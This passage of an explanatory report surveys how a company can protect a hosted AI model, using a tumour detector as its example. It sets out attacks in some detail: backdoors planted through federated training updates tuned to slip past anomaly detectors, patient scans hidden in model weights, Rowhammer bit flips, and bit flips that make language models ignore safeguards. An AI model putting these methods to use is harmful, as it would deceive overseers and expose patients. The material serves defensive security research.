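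This gives the phone's owner no shuffled weights to put back in order, and it is a sounder basis for the company's app than partial shielding if the phone's maker lets the secure system use the accelerator. However, it protects mainly against software attacks. TrustZone controls which programs can read the memory but does not by itself encrypt it, so someone who tapped the phone's memory could read the contents directly, without a dictionary of ciphertexts.

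## Whether tampering can be prevented or noticed

A host that already has a working copy of a model may have more reason to change it than to steal it. Suppose the tumour detector does not score blurred scans because it often misses tumours in them. A hospital with an old scanner might want a version that scores every scan. That version would still carry the company's name if it missed a cancer.

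How easily the company can prevent or notice tampering depends on where it happens. A stored file is fairly easy to protect, but a training update is much harder because a dishonest hospital's update can look like one from an honest hospital with unusual patients.

| Act | Who might gain | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the stored model | A host that wants to remove safeguards, or a reseller that wants to install a different model | A signature, checked by a program the host can't change |
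| Altering the model in memory | Someone who shares the machine and wants to sabotage the model | Error-correcting memory, and not sharing the machine |
| Returning a corrupted training update | A rival that takes part in the training, or an intruder at one hospital | Robust averaging and limits on the size of updates |
| Misreporting results | A hospital negotiating a price, or a host that saves money by running a smaller model | A neutral tester, attestation or a proof of correct computation |

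### Altering the stored model

The company can sign its weights file by calculating a hash of the file and signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody changes a single weight, the hash changes and the check fails. OpenSSF Model Signing is one scheme for doing this, and the Weight Custody Manifest can link to it.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a signature helps establish which file a publisher signed. It doesn't establish that the file is any good. If a hospital had corrupted the detector during training, the company would sign the corrupted version and the signature would still be valid.

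A signature mostly protects the hospital, for example against an intruder who swaps the file on its way from the company. It doesn't stop the hospital from tampering, because the hospital runs the program that checks the signature and can delete the check. Removing the rule about blurred scans may be as easy. If the rule is a few lines of the program, the hospital can delete those too. If the model learned the rule in training, the hospital can train it further on blurred scans until it stops refusing them.

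The company therefore needs the signature check to be in an attested program that the hospital can't change. The hospital can't retrain weights it can't read, so hardware that prevents copying also protects the safeguards. With only a contract, the company could inspect the hospital's copy now and then, but the hospital could keep an unaltered copy to show the inspector.

### Altering the model in memory

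A signature checked when the model loads doesn't protect the weights afterwards. On an ordinary server, an administrator can overwrite them in memory. Someone without an administrator's rights can sometimes change them with an attack called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, and repeatedly reading one row of cells can make charge leak from nearby rows until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse.

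In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They searched four sections of memory for 30 hours each and found only eight bits they could flip, but flipping one can be enough to damage a model. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, five of which hold an exponent that sets the size of the number. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, and that error spreads through every later layer.

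On ResNet50, a common image-recognition model, flipping one bit cut accuracy from about 80 per cent to under 0.1 per cent. This was the worst result of 50 attempts. The attackers couldn't choose which weight to damage, so they shifted the model in memory between attempts. Across five models, they needed eight attempts on average to remove more than 99 per cent of a model's accuracy. Two of the four bits they tried were in the less important digits of a weight, and flipping them did almost no harm.

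Lin and colleagues recommended error-correcting memory, as did NVIDIA. It stores extra check bits so that it can repair one flipped bit and detect two. On the A6000, error correction takes up about 6.5 per cent of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent.

That advice is now out of date for some cards. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer experiment. Some flips came in twos and threes, which the check bits can't repair. With error correction switched on, the A6000 crashed about once an hour, and the researchers used the flips to gain administrator rights over the whole computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August. Lin and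 colleagues suggest stronger error correction, monitoring the card's error counts for sudden jumps, and memory that counts how often a program activates each row.

The attack has limits that help the tumour company. The GPUThor team got no flips on the cards they tested with other or newer types of memory. To damage another customer's model, the attacker also has to share its GPU, and NVIDIA's confidential mode gives the whole GPU to one virtual machine. A detector that gets nearly everything wrong is also easy to notice, though a few well-chosen flips could do something less obvious. The GPUThor paper cites *PrisonBreak*, a study of getting language models to ignore their safeguards by flipping at most 25 bits.

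### Checking a few layers at random

A program can check the model's weights for changes while the model runs, but constantly rechecking every weight would be slow. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checks a random sample instead. It is for makers of phones and similar devices who want only their approved language model to run on their devices.

Before selling the device, the maker adjusts each layer slightly so that its outputs for certain secret inputs encode a string of bits. The model runs in ordinary memory. At intervals, the trusted execution environment copies in a few randomly chosen layers and runs the secret inputs through them. If any bit is wrong, the environment blocks the model.

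Suppose someone has altered 4 of a model's 32 layers and each check covers 8. The check misses the tampering only if all four altered layers are among the 24 it leaves out. The chance of that is 24/32 for the first altered layer, 23/31 for the second, and so on:

(24/32) × (23/31) × (22/30) × (21/29) ≈ 0.2955

One check therefore misses with probability 0.30. If each check draws a fresh sample, the chance that ten in a row all miss is 0.2955<sup>10</sup>, or about 5 in a million. In general, with *n* layers, *t* of them altered, *k* checked at a time and *r* checks, the chance of escaping is

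[C(*n* − *t*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)]<sup>*r*</sup>

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* layers from *n*.

Zhang and colleagues check 4 of the model's 32 layers after every 100 tokens. A 1,000-token conversation therefore gets ten checks, which leave a chance of about 3.5 in a thousand that tampering goes unnoticed. The checks slow the model by 8 to 9 per cent on average. When they retrained four layers of a Llama 3 model, all four failed the check.

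Someone who alters fewer layers is more likely to escape detection. If they alter one layer and each check covers eight, a single check misses the change three times in four, and ten checks all miss it nearly 6 per cent of the time. The chance that a hundred checks all miss it is negligible.

The calculation also assumes that every altered layer fails when the program tests it. AttestLLM gives each layer about 20 bits on average. A very small change to a layer might leave all of those bits intact, although it would change a hash of the layer.

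AttestLLM also assumes that the operating system is trustworthy, which is a more serious problem for the tumour company. A hospital's administrator controls the operating system, and might be able to submit the original layers for checking while running the altered ones. The assumption may be reasonable when the threat is a reseller who wants to install a different model on a phone.

### Returning a corrupted training update

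In federated training, a hospital doesn't have to break into anything to change the model, because the company asks it for new weights. In the earlier example of a training round, one weight came back as 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 from the three hospitals, and the average weighted by their scans was 0.35. Suppose the first hospital wants it to be 0.90. It submits 5.7 instead of 0.20:

(0.1 × 5.7) + (0.3 × 0.30) + (0.6 × 0.40) = 0.57 + 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.90

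A hospital with a tenth of the scans can set the shared weight to any value it likes, and can do the same with all thirty million weights. It doesn't need to know exactly what the others will send, because the weights hardly change late in training. If the shared value is 0.35 and the hospital wants 0.9, it can guess that the others will return about 0.35 and submit 5.85 itself. If they actually return 0.34 and 0.36, the average is 0.903.

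The hospital can also lie about how many scans it has. If it claims 9,000 instead of 1,000, its share of the average rises from a tenth to half. It then needs to submit only 1.43 to make the average 0.90, which looks much less suspicious.

The simplest defence is to take the median. The middle value of 0.30, 0.40 and 5.7 is 0.40, and it would still be 0.40 if the first hospital had submitted 5.7 million. Whatever that hospital submits, the result stays between 0.30 and 0.40.

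The median has a drawback even when everyone is honest, because it ignores how many scans each hospital has. It gives 0.30 for the original three values instead of 0.35. The company could use a weighted median, which counts each hospital's value once per scan. But the third hospital has 6,000 of the 10,000 scans, so the result would always be that hospital's value. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, calls this a dictatorship and reports it in a real collection of skin images from six centres, one of which held 53.4 per cent of the training images.

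Krum, another robust rule, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. It needs at least five participants to tolerate one attacker, so its guarantee doesn't cover the three hospitals. Medical networks are often this small. The real hospital networks in the benchmark Malkani used have two to six members, whereas researchers usually test robust rules on 20 to 100 simulated participants.

No rule can replace the data of a hospital that stops cooperating. Malkani separated the harm from losing that data from the harm done by the attack, by comparing each attack with a training run that left the attacker out. When the largest skin-image centre attacked, accuracy under rules that ignored its size fell by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points because its honest images were missing, and by only 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the attack. Under rules that depended on its size, the attack alone lowered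 accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 points. If the third hospital turned against the company, the company would do badly under any of these rules.

Robust rules can also penalise honest hospitals, because they give less influence to whichever one sends the most unusual updates. In Malkani's heart-disease data, that was the smallest hospital. The first hospital might also lose influence if it had an unusual scanner, even though the model may most need to learn from its patients.

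### Backdoors within the normal range

A careful attacker would add a backdoor rather than submit 5.7. A backdoor makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, the detector might find tumours normally but call any scan with a small white square in the corner healthy. Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because none of the test scans would have the square. A rival firm could add such a backdoor during training and publicise it after the detector went on sale.

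Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) ran the founding experiment in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. A hundred simulated participants trained a model to sort small photographs, and the attackers wanted it to classify cars with a certain feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds. The trigger was part of the scene, so nobody had to edit the photographs. In medical images, the trigger might be a particular brand of pacemaker.

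One attacker taking part in one round was enough to insert the backdoor. The attacker trained a model with the backdoor, then scaled up its update to survive the averaging, as the first hospital did with 5.7. Accuracy on the backdoor images immediately rose to almost 100 per cent, then gradually declined as the honest participants kept training. Accuracy on the main task was unaffected.

Scaling up makes an update stand out, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained the attacker's model to look normal. They minimised

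α ℓ<sub>class</sub> + (1 − α) ℓ<sub>anomaly</sub>

where the first loss measures mistakes on both ordinary and backdoor images, the second measures how far the model departs from what the server considers normal, and α sets the balance. They assumed that the attacker knows which detector the server uses.

An attacker who can take part in many rounds doesn't need to scale up its updates. If honest hospitals return values between 0.20 and 0.40 for a weight, the attacker can shift its own value by 0.01 without being noticed, and that value may even be the median. Small shifts in the same direction across thousands of weights, repeated every round, can add up to a backdoor.

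In *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controlled 10 of 100 participants and poisoned about a third of the images in each of their training batches. The server trained on small photographs for 300 rounds under attack. The table gives the share of triggered images that produced the attacker's answer, averaged over the last 30 rounds. The accuracy figures come from separate training runs without attackers.

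| How the server combined updates | Success with a fixed trigger | Success with an optimised trigger | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Median | 59.5% | 100% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean (drops the extremes) | 82.6% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 100% | 68.2% |

The median lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points and gave no protection from this attack. Krum stopped the fixed trigger and lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, but no rule in the table stopped a trigger that the attackers had optimised against the shared model. Krum also did badly against a different attack, in which all the attackers took part in one round and scaled up their updates. Those updates were close to one another, so Krum tended to choose one of them, and the attack succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time.

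Results from other settings differ widely. In *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a paper on detecting intruders on oilfield computer networks, a trimmed mean cut the backdoor's success from 100 per cent to about 5 per cent. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) used only four participants, fewer than Krum's guarantee requires, yet Krum cut a backdoor's success from 94.9 to 6.4 per cent. The median cut it only to 49.8 per cent, and failed completely against a cruder attack when two of the four participants were malicious. The tumour company would have to plant backdoors in its own model, with its three hospitals, to find out which rule works.

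### Hiding the updates from the server

All these rules require the server to see each hospital's update. But an update can leak information about patients, so hospitals often want to hide theirs with secure aggregation, which gives the server only the sum of the updates.

Each hospital first multiplies its update by its share of the scans. Each pair of hospitals also secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its weighted update and the other subtracts from its own. For example, the first and second hospitals might agree on 5, the first and third on 2, and the second and third on 7.

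| Hospital | Value times share | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | + 5 + 2 | 7.02 |
| Second | 0.09 | − 5 + 7 | 2.09 |
| Third | 0.24 | − 2 − 7 | −8.76 |
| Sum | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the right average without learning any hospital's value. Real systems use much larger random numbers. They also share each hospital's mask in pieces among the other hospitals, so that the others can remove it if that hospital loses its connection.

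If the first hospital submits 5.7, it sends 0.57 + 7 = 7.57 instead of 7.02, and the sum becomes 0.90. The server can't detect that 7.57 is wrong, because it doesn't have the masks. It can't take a median either, because it has only the sum. Even if the company later notices that the model is faulty, it can't identify the hospital responsible. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that secure aggregation makes their attack easier.

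A zero-knowledge proof can get round the conflict by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a hospital can prove that every number in its hidden update lies between −1 and 1. The first hospital could then submit at most 1, which would bring the average to 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.43 instead of 0.90. It could skew the average again in the next round, but the change would be slower and easier to notice. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) adds that a hospital can also prove that it carried out a training step correctly, though larger proofs require more computation.

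*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) combines size limits with secure aggregation for large groups. Some earlier systems had to abandon a round when they found a bad update, but Armadillo excludes the participant that sent it and finishes the round in three exchanges of messages. Its settings assume that at most 5 per cent of participants are malicious, a limit that one malicious hospital in a group of three would exceed. Ma and colleagues reject an older scheme because each participant's work grows with the square of the number of participants, but this hardly matters with three hospitals.

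Limiting the size of updates doesn't stop a backdoor that stays within the limit. In the oilfield tests, neither a size limit nor random noise had any effect on a subtle backdoor when used alone. Using both, and also limiting the size of the combined update, cut the backdoor's success rate to 15 per cent and lowered the model's overall score from 0.708 to 0.680. Adding more noise cut the success rate to 9 per cent but lowered the score to 0.615.

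Another approach lets the server filter the updates but requires it to prove that it did so honestly. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), each participant publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes its update without revealing it. The server compares the updates' directions, leaves out those that disagree too much and averages the rest. It then proves that it followed these rules without revealing any update or how many it rejected. Keeping the rejections secret makes it harder for an attacker to learn by trial and error which updates get through.

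The company could also combine the three updates inside a trusted execution environment. The program there could take their median, while the company's staff saw only the result. This is probably the most practical solution for three hospitals, if they trust the hardware. The company would still have to choose a combining rule that stops backdoors.

### Misreporting results

A host can leave the model unaltered but lie about how well it performed or whether it was used. For example, the third hospital might test the detector on 1,000 scans, find that it gets 920 right, and report 850 to get a lower price. A research centre that the company hires to run the detector might run a smaller model instead to save money.

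If the company knows the weights and the inputs, it can check the centre's arithmetic with much less work than redoing it. Suppose a layer has two rows of weights, (1, 2) and (3, 4), and receives two scans as (5, 7) and (6, 8). The centre reports 19 and 43 for the first scan and 22 and 50 for the second. The company picks a random number, say 2, multiplies the first row by it and adds the second row, which gives (5, 8). It then combines each scan's reported results in the same way, which gives 81 for the first scan and 94 for the second.

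| Scan | Combined row applied to the scan | Reported results combined the same way |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 × 5 + 8 × 7 = 81 | 2 × 19 + 43 = 81 |
| Second | 5 × 6 + 8 × 8 = 94 | 2 × 22 + 50 = 94 |

If the centre had reported 51 instead of 50, the last total would be 95 and the check would fail. A real layer may have thousands of rows, so the company can multiply each row by a random number and add the results into a single row. The centre would have to guess those random numbers in advance to get a false answer past the check.

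A hospital can't do this check because it isn't supposed to see the weights, but it can verify a zero-knowledge proof instead. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, and the host proves that each answer comes from those weights and that scan. Unlike attestation, such a proof doesn't depend on a chip resisting attack, but producing one takes far more computing than running the model. For now, attestation is more practical for a large model.

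| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The file is the one the company signed | Whether the host is running that file |
| Attestation | The approved program is running on genuine hardware | Whether the program is safe and the hardware has withstood attack |
| Proof of correct computation | The answer follows from the committed weights and the given input | Whether the weights and the input are honest |

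Either attestation or a proof would stop the third hospital from falsely reporting 850 correct answers. But the hospital could change the recorded diagnoses of 70 scans that the detector had got right, and an unaltered program would then count 850. The company could ask a neutral radiologist to re-read 50 of the 1,000 scans, chosen at random after the hospital had committed to its diagnoses. The sample would include at least one of the 70 altered scans about 98 per cent of the time. Radiologists disagree about some scans, though, so one mismatch wouldn't prove that the hospital had cheated.

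## Whether a data owner can trust a model it may not inspect

The protections that stop a hospital from copying or altering the tumour detector also stop it from seeing what the detector does with its scans. The conflict follows from four premises:

1. The company hides the weights from the hospital, and perhaps the architecture and training code too.
2. The hidden program has to read the scans in plain form to do its work.
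3. The program has to send something back to the company, such as improved weights or a test score.
4. The hospital can't tell whether that output contains scans without inspecting the program that produced it.

If all four are true, the better the company hides its model, the less the hospital can check that the model isn't leaking data. Attestation doesn't help much, because the hospital would be approving a program it hasn't read.

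The fourth premise is false when the output is small enough. Suppose the third hospital tests the detector on 1,000 scans in a sealed machine, and only the number of correct answers leaves. That number has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about ten bits. A malicious detector could use it to send a message by getting some scans wrong on purpose, but ten bits can't hold even a single point of a CT scan, which takes up 16. If the company instead trains the detector on the scans and takes away its thirty million 32-bit weights, 960 million bits leave the hospital. A hospital can therefore let a company test a hidden model on its scans fairly safely, but training is much harder to make safe.

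Everyday use should also be safe, because the answers go to the hospital's own radiologists. But some measures that protect the model open a channel back to the company. A lease on the decryption key requires regular messages to the key broker, and the company may want a sealed log of queries. The hospital could insist on a short message that it can read, containing only a licence number, the date and the number of scans. Even then, the random-looking keys in an attestation exchange could hide a few bytes.

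### How scans can leave inside a model

Some leaks are accidental. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) warns that neural networks can memorise training data even when their developers have not overtrained them.

Training updates can reveal more than a finished model because each one depends on fewer scans. Take the simple detector with weights of 2 and 4 and an intercept of −3. A hospital trains it for one step on a single tumour with a diameter of 1.5 and a brightness of 0.5. The log-odds are 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so the detector returns 0.8808, and the error is 0.8808 − 1 = −0.1192. The gradient for each weight is the error times the matching input, and the gradient for the intercept is the error itself:

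(−0.1192 × 1.5, −0.1192 × 0.5, −0.1192) = (−0.1788, −0.0596, −0.1192)

Anyone who sees these three numbers can divide the first two by the third to get 1.5 and 0.5, the hospital's private measurements. When a deep network trains on many scans, the update blends them together, so an attacker has to search for images that would have produced the same update. *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy* (Ziller, Usynin and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that reconstructed medical images from federated learning. The images were detailed enough to show that a patient was missing a breast, which suggests a history of breast cancer.

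A program can also hide scans in the weights on purpose. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, imagined a dishonest supplier of training code. The data owner runs the code in a secure environment, and the supplier sees only the finished model. One method hides data in the least important digits of each weight. If a weight is 0.803712, the code can replace the last three digits with 200, the brightness of one point in a scan, to get 0.803200. The model's answers hardly change, and the supplier can read off the 200 later. In their tests, a text classifier with data encoded in its weights leaked 70 per cent of its 10,000 training documents without losing any accuracy.

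A supplier can also extract data from a model whose weights it never sees. In one experiment, the training code added artificial pictures to the training set and gave each a label that encoded one bit of the private data. The supplier later submitted the same pictures to the model and read the bits from its answers. The attack recovered 17 complete photographs from a model that classified faces by gender. Sealing the weights inside hardware therefore doesn't protect the data owner if the supplier can query the finished model.

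*Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2025) describes a similar theft of CT and MRI scans. The researchers used a neural network to compress each scan into a short code, then hid the codes in a second model that still outlined organs or tumours as it was supposed to. Outside the data owner's system, a decoder turned the codes back into scans that were hard to tell from the originals. The codes for CT scans were 67 times smaller than files made by gzip, a standard compression program.

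One hiding place is the last 16 bits of each 32-bit weight, which would give the tumour detector 60 megabytes of hidden space. If gzip halved the size of a 157-megabyte scan, the shorter code would be about 1.2 megabytes, and one copy of the detector could carry about 50 scans. Over a hundred rounds of federated learning, the third hospital's updates could carry about 5,000 of its 6,000 scans. *Data Stealing Attack on Medical Images* (2022), an earlier paper on the attack, points out that a server could collect codes from each site this way.

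### Reading the code and limiting what leaves

The hospital could ask to review the training code without seeing the weights. This would reveal the company's training methods and probably its architecture, though the company might agree to show them to a neutral reviewer.

A reviewer could easily miss the theft. Song and colleagues' code for hiding data in the signs of weights looks like regularisation, a standard technique for stopping a model from fitting its training data too closely. In one version of Li and colleagues' attack, the attacker presents the compression network as a pretrained model that improves accuracy. The code that loads it could look normal, because the compression depends on weights the reviewer hasn't seen.

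A sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, lets the company keep all its code secret. If the sandbox blocks network access, the program can't send scans over the internet, but it can still hide them in the weights that the hospital has agreed to release, as in Song and colleagues' experiment.

The hospital therefore also has to limit the output. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a British pilot that did this for statistics shared between countries. A trusted execution environment added up the figures from both sites, so neither saw the other's raw numbers. It then added random noise to each total and hid any result below 5. This works for a table of patient counts, but hiding small values in a detector would remove most of its weights and make it unusable.

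The hospital could round off the last 16 bits of each weight. That would remove the 60-megabyte hiding place but leave each weight's plus or minus sign, and thirty million signs can hold 3.75 megabytes, enough for about three compressed scans. Adding noise would ruin the most compact codes, but Li and colleagues describe how an attacker could switch to larger codes that withstand noise and steal fewer scans. They also suggest that the data owner run the last part of the training itself, so that every weight changes. The company would then have to trust the hospital with readable weights, or both would have to approve a program to run that training inside protected hardware.

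### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any one scan. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one scan and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.52, e<sup>ε</sup> is 1.68, so apart from the tiny allowance δ, no result is more than 1.68 times as likely with a patient's scan as without it. Someone studying the finished model could therefore learn very little about whether that scan was used. If ε is 5, the factor is 148, a much weaker guarantee.

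The usual method for neural networks limits each scan's gradient to a maximum length before adding the gradients together. If the maximum is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The program then adds enough random noise to the total to obscure any one scan's contribution. Each training step reveals a little more about the scans, so the hospital sets a limit on the total ε, called a privacy budget, and stops training when the total reaches it.

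The noise also makes models less accurate. Ziller and colleagues measured the loss on two medical tasks, both with δ at 0.00001.

| Task | Measure | Score without privacy | Score with privacy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding pneumonia in children's chest X-rays | Ranking of sick above healthy patients | 0.960 | 0.848 | 0.52 |
| The same task with less noise | Ranking of sick above healthy patients | 0.960 | 0.882 | 2.69 |
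| Outlining the liver in CT scans | Overlap with the correct outline | 0.950 | 0.943 | 0.12 |

At the stricter setting, the pneumonia model ranked a randomly chosen sick child above a healthy one about 85 times in 100, compared with 96 without privacy protection. That would be a serious loss for a tumour detector. The loss in outlining livers was tiny, and Ziller and colleagues could not say how much of the difference came from the task, the model or the training method. The company would have to measure the loss on its own detector, and newer methods may do better than these 2021 results.

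More scans help because the same amount of noise matters less in a larger total. But the privacy guarantee is weaker for a patient with several scans in the dataset. With ten scans and an ε of 0.52 for each, the patient's ε is about 5.2. The hospital also has to make sure that the company's secret code can't skip adding the noise.

### Protecting the model, code and data at once

Citadel++, a system from Nokia Bell Labs and two universities, ensures that the noise is added without anyone inspecting the model or its training code. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of party: dataset owners, a model owner, a provider that operates the service and a cloud provider that supplies the machines. Each party has to trust the protected hardware, but not the other parties.

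The three hospitals and the tumour company would each encrypt their files and upload them to the cloud. The company's code would calculate gradients in a separate protected virtual machine for each hospital's scans. Another protected machine would use the gradients to update the model, and another would coordinate the work and produce the noise. A key broker would release the decryption keys and then delete its copies, so the company couldn't train on the same scans again without the hospitals' involvement. The service's own code is public, but the company's code would stay secret.

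The company's code runs in a sandbox where it can communicate only with the service's code. Each training round starts a new process with a clean set of files, so the code can't save scans from one round and leak them in another.

The coordinating machine sends each hospital's machine a random mask, as in secure aggregation, but the masks add up to the privacy noise instead of zero. Suppose the hospitals' contributions to one number are 0.02, 0.09 and 0.24, and their masks are 7, −3 and −3.98. The updating machine receives 7.02, −2.91 and −3.74. Each looks random, but they add up to 0.37, which is the true total of 0.35 plus noise of 0.02. Even if the company and two of the hospitals worked together, the third hospital's scans would still have the full protection of the noise.

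The added noise protects individual scans only if the system limits how much each scan can affect the total. A malicious program that receives 64 scans together might return 64 gradients that all encode the same scan, making that scan's effect on the total much larger than the noise was meant to hide. Starting a new process each round wouldn't prevent this, so a hospital should ask how the system keeps scans in the same batch separate.

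The sandbox slowed training by 44.3 per cent for a small network for recognising handwritten digits, but by 3.6 per cent for a much larger language model, both with batches of 64. As with encrypted traffic to a GPU, the fixed overhead matters less for larger models. Citadel++ was up to 543 times as fast as Pencil, a system based on cryptography, when both ran on ordinary processors. With weaker privacy settings, its models matched or nearly matched the accuracy of models trained without noise.

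Chen and colleagues caution that this kind of training makes larger models less accurate if they start from scratch. The tumour company could lose less accuracy by starting from its existing detector. But the hospitals would have to send encrypted copies of their scans off-site, and the system doesn't fully protect against side-channel or physical attacks. Someone who broke the hardware's protection could get both the scans and the model.

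### How public research environments release models

In Britain, researchers often study confidential health records in trusted research environments, secure computer systems that let them analyse data without taking it away. Under a set of principles called the Five Safes, the environment's staff must independently check every result before releasing it. They are used to checking tables, for example for figures that describe only one or two patients. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) warned that the existing checks were unsuitable for trained models.

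*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents software built to help staff make these decisions. Before training, it warns researchers about settings that are likely to make a model memorise records. After training, it attacks the model and reports the results. One attack tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Another removes one value from a record and checks whether the model helps to recover it more often for training records than for others.

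Some of these attacks need only the model's saved predictions, so the company could keep the weights hidden from the staff. But the attacks look for signs of memorised data in the predictions, so they would probably miss scans hidden in the last digits of the weights, which hardly affect the predictions.

The European Health Data Space Regulation (EU 2025/327) takes a similar approach across the EU. A company that wants to reuse health records must get a permit and work in a secure processing environment. It may download only non-personal data, such as anonymous statistics, after a public authority has checked the request. The tumour company could have trouble showing that its trained weights are non-personal. Most of the rules on reuse apply from March 2029.

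### Testing a private model with private questions

Organisations that test AI models have the same problem as the hospitals. If they send their questions to the developer, the developer may train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the model's later scores too high. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect the testers' secrets particularly poorly.

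In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tested a solution with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how they ran a model and test questions from two organisations inside a protected NVIDIA H100. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's, and the test data was five rows from a biology dataset. Agreeing on the code and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the result. Both sides could read all the code and the model's architecture. The pilot therefore showed that two organisations could agree on and run a joint test, but not that they would trust the system with real secrets.

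*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a way for customers to check that they are using the model that passed the test. The protected machine signs a record linking the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Customers can later ask for evidence that their answers came from the same model. The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, compressed to four bits each, on Amazon machines without GPUs. It answered 51.4 per cent of a set of exam questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for a less compressed version on an ordinary GPU. It also cost about 48 times as much per token, mostly because it ran without a GPU, and produced fewer than two tokens a second.

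The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside organisations had tested a private Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without being able to see its weights, using confidential questions that Google could not see. One tester, the AI evaluation research institute AVERI, used questions that no model had ever processed.

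*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a way to check secret code without reading it. The model owner blacks out the parts it wants to hide, and a program checks that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data anywhere, such as adding two tables of numbers. The tester reads the rest. A hospital could then check that a hidden program has no way to send data out, although a trained model could still contain scans.

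The Gemini test didn't fully achieve this. Some of the model's code used Google's own functions, and replacing them would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted code that nobody outside Google had fully checked. Google's services also verified the attestation report, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched the published source. The test ran in Google's cloud, so AVERI had to trust Google not to attack the hardware physically. A hospital that wanted to test the tumour detector on private scans could rely less on the company by choosing a host that the company doesn't control.

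## Whether a stolen copy can be recognised and its owner helped by law

Contracts, chips and encryption can all fail to stop a hospital from copying the tumour detector. The company can prepare by making its model traceable, so that it can recognise a copy and take the thief to court. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that theft is difficult to prevent but that ways of identifying a stolen model are a powerful deterrent.

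Marking a model takes few resources and no special chip. The mark stays in the file wherever it is copied, including to a phone or a server with no outside connection. Mistral's leaked model, for example, carried a watermark. Marking also works with every other protection. But a mark can't recover a stolen file, and it deters only people who expect the company to find the copy and win in court.

### Three ways to recognise a model

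One kind of watermark is a string of bits hidden in the weights. To read a bit, the company multiplies each of some chosen weights by a secret number and adds up the products. A positive total counts as a 1 and a negative total as a 0. Suppose three weights are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, and their multipliers are 1, 2 and −1. The total is 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.4, so the bit is 0. If the company wants a 1, it adds a penalty to the training loss that shrinks as the total rises. Training might then move the weights to 0.5, −0.1 and 0.1. The total becomes 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2, which counts as a 1.

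The company repeats this with other multipliers to write more bits. An unmarked model would match a random 40-bit string with a probability of 1 in 2<sup>40</sup>, or about one in a trillion. But checking the bits requires reading the suspect's weights, and a thief who sells the copy's answers over the internet won't show them.

A second kind of watermark appears in the model's answers. The owner takes pictures unrelated to the model's task, gives each a random wrong label and trains the model to return those labels. The pictures are called triggers, and the method is a deliberate backdoor. The owner can test a suspect model just by submitting the triggers as an ordinary customer. Hospitals may object to a backdoor in a diagnostic program, even one that responds only to the triggers.

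A fingerprint requires no change to the model, so it doesn't reduce its accuracy. The owner can look for slightly altered images that its own model gets wrong and other models get right. If the owner has access to the suspect model's weights, it can also compare them directly with its own. *SELF* (2025) does this with singular values and eigenvalues, numbers that summarise a table of weights and can stay the same when a thief shuffles it. The fingerprint of a Llama 2 model stayed close to the original even after further training had made the model significantly worse.

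Many papers on language models also use "fingerprint" for marks that the owner embeds, which are really watermarks.

### How strong a match has to be

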